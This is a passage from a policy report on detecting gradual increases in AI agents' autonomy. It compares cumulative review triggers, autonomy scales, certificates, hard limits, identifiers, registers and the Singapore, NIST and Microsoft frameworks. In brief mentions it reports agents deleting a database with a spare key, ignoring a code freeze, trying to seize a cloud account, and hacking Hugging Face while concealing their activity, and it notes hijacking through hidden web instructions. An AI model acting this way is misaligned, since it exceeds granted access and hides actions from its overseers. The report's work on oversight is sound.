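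The developer may not know about any of this. CERRE doubts that companies can monitor everything customers do with a model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another. It finds that a provider may know little about what even a small number of customers do. The code asks developers to take account of how others use their models, but one bookkeeping agent will not materially change the overall pattern of use. The developer can test how the model handles payments in general without testing any limit this agent has on a single invoice.

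Supervision is divided too. Cuatrecasas explains that under the amended AI Act, the AI Office has exclusive authority over a system built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group makes both, with some exceptions. National authorities generally supervise systems built by a different company, so the office that receives the reports on the model is usually not the one responsible for the bookkeeping agent.

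The PocketOS deletion followed the same pattern. Even a perfect review of Anthropic's model would not have covered the key the start-up left in its code. When the developer of the bookkeeping firm's model releases a successor, the firm can switch to it by changing a line in a settings file. The developer will have reviewed the new model before release, but no rule requires anyone to test it with the firm's tools and clients' bank accounts.

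## Proposals for catching gradual increases in agent autonomy

No rule required anyone to compare the bookkeeping firm's June agent, which could pay invoices without approval, with the last version anyone had examined. Researchers, regulators and companies have suggested ways to ensure that comparison, or to limit the damage if nobody makes it. Several of these methods already work in other fields, but hardly anyone has tried them on an AI agent's permissions.

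### Measuring change from the last reviewed version

Suppose a rule requires a review whenever a single update raises an agent's daily payment limit by more than 25 per cent. A firm could raise the limit by 20 per cent five times without triggering a review, and the limit would then be about 2.5 times as high (1.2⁵). A cumulative trigger compares each version with the last reviewed version. The first increase takes the limit to 1.2 times the reviewed figure and the second would take it to 1.44 times, so the firm needs a review before making the second increase.

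If the reviewers approve, the higher limit becomes the new baseline, and the fourth increase triggers another review. The firm gains nothing by taking smaller steps, since a trading model whose orders grow by 2 per cent a week would still come up for review in the twelfth week. The rule also spares reviewers from many trivial cases. Each review requires growth of more than a quarter since the last, so growth to 2.5 times the original level can cause four reviews at most, even if it comes in a hundred updates.

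CERRE suggests that the EU check periodically whether small updates add up, which is a loose version of this idea. The earlier Anthropic and Google DeepMind policies used a stricter version, but based it on computing power and training. No company or regulator appears to have set a numerical trigger for cumulative increases in what an agent may do.

Separate thresholds can miss growth that is spread over several quantities. If the agent makes 20 per cent more payments a day and each can be 20 per cent larger, neither figure crosses the threshold, but the money it can move in a day rises by 44 per cent. A good rule would therefore track that total. The baseline can also drift upwards through reviews. If five successive reviews each approve a 44 per cent rise, the limit grows more than sixfold, so reviewers should see the original figure as well as the last approved one.

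Some of the most important changes can't be measured as a percentage, such as whether an agent needs a person's consent to pay an invoice. A cumulative rule would also need a list of changes that always trigger a review, such as removing an approval step or giving an agent its first access to a bank account.

### Why autonomy is hard to put on one scale

A single autonomy score would make these rules much simpler, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, found no standard way to classify or measure autonomy. They still think gradations are worth having because, without them, regulators may apply the same requirements to an agent that follows a fixed workflow and to one that acts independently. That would burden the simple agent or leave the independent one with too little oversight.

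The existing scales measure different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, found that some rate how well the agent performs tasks, while others look at the role of the agent or the user when they work together. The survey also states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Seven months earlier, however, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had placed some browser agents and office workflow agents at the top of a five-level scale, where the agent runs with full autonomy and the user only watches.

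That scale comes from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025). They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to work without its user, and they treat it as a design choice separate from the agent's ability.

| Level | User's role | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the tasks and can take over the agent's part at any time |
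| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and works |
| 4 | Approver | Approves consequential steps and supplies missing items such as passwords |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and switch the agent off, but nothing else |

The same model with the same tools could work at any level of autonomy. Asked for a report on the economic effects of generative AI, it might suggest search terms to the user at level 1 and deliver a finished report at level 5.

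*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) proposes another five-step scale, based on how much the model controls what the program does. On the lowest step, the model has no effect on what the program does next, and on the highest it writes and runs new code. The two scales can rank the same products in opposite orders. A coding agent that asks before running each command it writes is at level 4 or below on Feng and colleagues' scale, but at or near the top of Mitchell and colleagues'. An email sorter that files every message in one of two folders, and that the user can only switch off, is at level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale but only on the second step of Mitchell and colleagues'. A rule that required review "above level 3" would therefore apply to different products depending on which scale it used.

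On the official scale for self-driving cars, a system at a higher level can do less of the driving than one at a lower level. SAE International, an engineering standards body, published the scale in 2014, with levels from 0 to 5. At level 2 the car steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. At level 3 the car drives itself under stated conditions, and the driver must take over when alerted. Mercedes' first level 3 system worked only in slow motorway traffic, while Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, which could steer through a city, was level 2 because the driver had to supervise it.

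The levels also affected which cars regulators examined. California required a permit to test autonomous vehicles, which it defined as level 3 and above. In 2020 Tesla told the state that its software was level 2, so the permit rules did not apply. Developers of AI agents could avoid similar rules by keeping a person nominally in charge, much as a weapon maker can avoid the Pentagon's senior review by having an operator select each target.

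### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. They suggest the UK AI Security Institute, METR or a private company could do this. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below the stated level. The body would run its own private tests before issuing the certificate.

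A certificate would apply only to a particular model, set of tools and working environment, and a change to any of them could invalidate it. The bookkeeping firm would probably have had to renew its certificate in March, when the agent gained access to bank accounts, even though nobody had changed the model.

If the updates are minor, however, the body could renew its approval more quickly because it had already approved the old version. A series of quick renewals, each relying on the one before, could let autonomy grow, much as medical devices drift from their predicates. The body could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one it had tested in full.

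The proposed test of autonomy also mixes autonomy with ability, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep apart. The tester first gives the agent tasks with no human help. An agent that reaches a chosen score is at level 5. Otherwise the tester adds approvals in the next round, then advice, and continues until the agent succeeds. An agent that cannot pay an invoice without consent would fail the first round, as it should. But a clumsy agent that pays invoices without asking anyone might also fail, because it pays the wrong amounts. It could then receive a lower level than a competent agent with the same freedom, although it is more dangerous.

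"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" also acknowledges that users may approve a level 4 agent's requests without reading them. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, so a level 4 certificate would be weak evidence that a person is in control. The certificate would be more useful if it included how often real users catch a planted mistake.

No organisation appears to issue autonomy certificates, but Staufer and colleagues have applied the levels to 30 products and found that a single product often covers several. ChatGPT ranged from level 1 when answering questions to level 4 when acting on websites. HubSpot's business agents were at levels 1 to 3 while a customer set them up, but could then run at level 5, triggered by an event such as a change in a database. A certificate based on the maximum level would rate these agents at level 5 however carefully a customer had set them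 up.

### The case for never building fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, want developers to stop short of the highest level of autonomy, where an agent can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints". They reviewed agent products and research, listed the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and accuracy, and considered how each is affected as the user gives up control. They concluded that the risks to people grow with an agent's autonomy.

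Language models make mistakes that look correct, and Mitchell and colleagues argue that these become more serious as agents gain autonomy. A model that only chooses a tool may choose the wrong one, but when a model plans many steps, early mistakes affect later ones. If each step has a 1 per cent chance of error, an agent has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without one. An attacker can also hijack an agent and have it send out confidential information, which may help the attacker find more victims. Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, for instance in an agent that helps a blind person use a busy staircase, but they think agents that leave people some control offer a better balance.

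But human control does not always reduce risk. Anthropic's automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. This suggests that the kind of limits placed on an agent matters more than whether a person approves each step. It does not justify removing every constraint, since the check is itself a constraint that people set in advance. Feng and colleagues also think level 5 agents may be suitable in closed environments, or where users would make the result worse.

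A ban would only partly help against gradual increases in autonomy. A company can loosen an agent's constraints a little at a time, and someone would still have to decide when they had become too loose to count as constraints. The ban would give reviewers a limit to enforce, but it would not specify when they should check whether an agent had passed it.

### Approvals that expire, and changes approved in advance

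An approval with an end date forces a review even if nobody notices a change. The owner must show that the system is still acceptable, or the approval lapses. The Pentagon's 2012 directive set an end date for the policy itself, but the department later removed it.

Under the EU AI Act, a certificate from an outside assessment body expires after at most four years for a stand-alone high-risk system and five for AI built into regulated products. Most providers of stand-alone systems assess themselves, so they have no certificate to expire. Four years is also a long time for an agent, since a company that changed its agent every seven weeks would make about 30 changes before the certificate ran out.

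Shorter approval periods would catch more of these increases, but they need enough reviewers. In 2023 the EU postponed its deadlines for older medical devices by several years, because the assessment bodies could not review them all in time and hospitals might have run short of devices. Regulators will probably do the same with AI agents if many businesses depend on an agent whose approval is about to lapse. Expiry may work better for single permissions. A firm could let its agent's access to a bank account lapse every 30 days unless a manager renews it. Renewing takes little work, and forgetting to renew does no great harm.

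The FDA's change plans work in the opposite way, letting a company make the changes listed in its plan without returning for approval. A similar plan for an AI agent might allow a higher payment limit after 10,000 payments with fewer than ten errors. The company could then expand the agent's autonomy in steps that reviewers had already considered. The safety of this approach would depend on who approves the plan and whether the plan lets the company remove a human check.

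### Hard limits on spending, access and time

Limits on an agent's actions work even when nobody has noticed that the agent has changed. The best precedent is the kind of capital limit that Knight failed to connect to its trading system. A bookkeeping firm could similarly cap the money its agent can send. With a cap of $500 per payment, the agent could still send $50,000 in 100 payments, so the firm would also need a daily cap.

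Access limits are just as simple. A key that can read a database but not delete from it would have protected PocketOS from its agent. A time limit could stop the agent after an hour until someone reviews its work and restarts it. Software outside the model has to enforce each of these limits, and none enforced Replit's code freeze.

Some products have such limits. Staufer and colleagues found documented sandboxes or similar isolation for nine of the 30 agents, but another nine had no documented safeguards against harmful actions. Twenty agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, but four that ran autonomously did not. On some business platforms, users could only stop every agent at once.

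Hard limits are less useful where the harm has no obvious measure. A cap of 50 emails a day doesn't prevent one email from revealing a client's tax records. Limits also tend to rise when they get in the way of work, and the person who raises them is often the person they inconvenience. A cumulative trigger would help here by requiring another review when a limit has risen too far since the last one. Because the limits are numbers, the increase can be measured exactly.

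### Identifiers and registers

Outsiders can't compare two versions of an agent if they can't tell which agent they're dealing with. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), by Alan Chan and colleagues, proposed attaching an identifier to some of an agent's outputs, such as a purchase, so that people could trace the action to the agent's user, its developer and the company running it. The identifier could lead to an "agent card" with more information.

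*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of a system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier, much as each aircraft has its own registration as well as a model name. The case for this is strongest when an agent makes financial transactions or contacts real people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that an identifier could help investigators after an accident and let them restrict only the agent causing harm. But attackers could steal identifiers or use them to find particular agents and their users.

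Outsiders also have little use for an identifier that is only meaningful inside one company. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work within one organisation's systems, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. A bank investigating a suspicious payment would need the global identifier, and the bookkeeping firm would need to match it to its own records.

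A register would keep this information in one place. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes one that ties each agent to a legally responsible person and to the documents that define its authority. The same paper describes the EU's registration duty for providers of listed high-risk systems as a first step, though the duty covers a narrow class. *AICID* (2026) describes a small working example in science, a prototype that gives each AI contributor to research a permanent number and a public page.

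An AICID record must name the model and its version, the type of agent and the person who operates it. It does not have to list the agent's tools, permissions or approval settings, so it would not show that an agent had been given a new password. To catch gradual increases in autonomy, a register would have to record all three and keep the old entries when they change. Companies may resist publishing a list of what their agents can access, since it would help attackers. A regulator could keep the sensitive part confidential, as regulators already do with some other business records.

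Few agents still sign their web requests in a way that lets websites verify where the requests came from. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, only ChatGPT Agent did. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

### Public documentation and incident reports

The AI Agent Index is a public record of what companies disclose about their agents. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) published the first edition, *The AI Agent Index*, and found plenty of information about what agents could do but little about safety. The second edition covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025, with 45 items of information on each. For eight items about safety, Staufer and colleagues found nothing public in 135 of 240 cases (eight items for each of the 30 agents). Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself rather than just the model.

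Products that tend to run with less supervision had larger gaps in their safety information. About two thirds was missing for business workflow agents and 60 per cent for browser agents, compared with 44 per cent for chat products. Companies may have done testing that they did not publish, but an outsider trying to tell whether a workflow agent had become more autonomous would often have nothing to compare.

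The index's two editions are also hard to compare, because the researchers changed the selection criteria and the questions between them. They worked from documents, websites and demonstrations and did not test how agents behave. If a future edition keeps the same questions and records approval settings for the same products, it could become an easy way to check for gradual increases in autonomy. This would depend on companies' cooperation, and only four of the 30 commented substantively on their entries.

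Incident reports can reveal increases in autonomy that no one documented. Staufer and colleagues found known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of the 30 agents. Many of these incidents and concerns involved hidden instructions on web pages. But such reports come after the agent has gained the access that made the incident possible, and California's reporting duty covers only extreme cases.

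Reports of near misses would give earlier warning. In American aviation, NASA has collected such reports confidentially since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. AI companies already have comparable information, such as Anthropic's record of the agent that tried to take full control of a cloud account. Collecting such cases from many companies could show which permissions cause trouble. Companies would need some protection from blame, or they would have a reason to record less.

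### Singapore, NIST and Microsoft in 2026

Singapore announced a framework for agentic AI on 22 January 2026. The government described it as the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) lists its four parts: assessing and limiting risks at the start, making people meaningfully accountable, using technical controls, and helping users act responsibly. Singapore updated the framework on 20 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Updated Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

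The framework is for organisations that deploy agents, including those that buy them from someone else, so it would cover the bookkeeping firm if the firm operated in Singapore. A firm that wrote down its agent's limits before using it would have a baseline for later comparison. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, although firms remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

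The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work on agent standards in early 2026. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* says NIST wants people to adopt agents widely and with confidence, and wants agents to work securely for their users and with one another. Its plans, summarised in ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), include industry-led standards, open-source protocols and research on agent security and identity. The identity research could make identifiers practical. But a secure agent with a verified identity can still gain autonomy month by month, so these standards would need a review trigger alongside them.

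Microsoft published a 37-page draft of its Humanist AI Code of Conduct on 14 September, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The code ranks human control above finishing the task. A model that can finish a job only by breaking the code should leave the job unfinished, because any violation counts as a failure. *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026) reports that the model must also never resist correction or shutdown. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, called the subject urgent after about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face in July and sometimes tried to conceal their activity.

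Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, reports that under the draft, models must stay within the bounds their operators request and may not expand their goals on their own. Any agents they delegate work to must follow limits at least as strict and obey shutdown instructions. Under these rules, an agent that found a spare password, as the PocketOS agent did, should not use it for an unrelated purpose.

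The rules address increases in autonomy that the model causes, but in practice people cause many of them. When a user switches off approval prompts or a product team adds a tool, the model's bounds widen, so it can do far more than before and still comply with the code. The code also applies only to Microsoft's in-house models. Microsoft plans to use the final version in training from 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how well it works. A trained habit is also less certain than a limit that software enforces.

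### The costs of more review

Certificates could overwhelm the people who issue them. One online list that Staufer and colleagues cite has more than 600 agent products. If each product had seven changes a year, each needing a two-week review, the work would require about 175 full-time reviewers. With a cumulative trigger that caused two reviews a year for each product, about 50 would be enough. These figures are illustrative, but they show how much the workload depends on which changes trigger a review. An overloaded office would also have a strong reason to approve minor updates without looking closely.

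Companies can fill in forms without learning anything, as Knight did when it assessed its trading controls and missed the fault. A review is harder to fake if the company must show that a safeguard works, for instance by planting a harmful request and recording whether the limit or the reviewer stops it.

Large companies would find these proposals easier to follow. A $50,000 review is a minor expense for OpenAI, but could stop a firm with 30 employees from selling its agent. Larger firms can also spend more time influencing the rules. The law firm Pillsbury advised institutions that taking part early in NIST's work may let them help shape standards before those standards affect purchasing and supervision. Regulators could reduce the burden by exempting any agent that works under low hard limits, whoever makes it. Since nearly all the agents in the index run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models,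 small firms could also rely on shared tests of those models and pay only to test their own tools and permissions.

These drawbacks would be easier to judge if somebody tested the proposals against past events. Hard limits have the best record so far, while certificates and numerical triggers for permissions are still only ideas. Researchers could apply several possible triggers to the version history of a real coding agent, count how many reviews each would have required, and check whether a review would have come before a known accident. For Replit, they would check whether any trigger would have applied when the agent gained access to customers' live databases. The companies would have to cooperate because they hold most of the records researchers need, including which settings customers used.

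People could also come to treat a published level as standard. If an outside body certified several bookkeeping agents at level 4, a competitor could present level 4 as the accepted standard for the trade, even if the body had approved it only for small payments and attentive users. Customers might also take a higher level as a sign of a better product. Similarly, supervised ship guns gained acceptance under particular conditions, and the Pentagon later extended their exemption to robot boats. A certificate would be harder to apply too broadly if it listed its conditions next to the level, and if companies had to produce new evidence to drop a condition.
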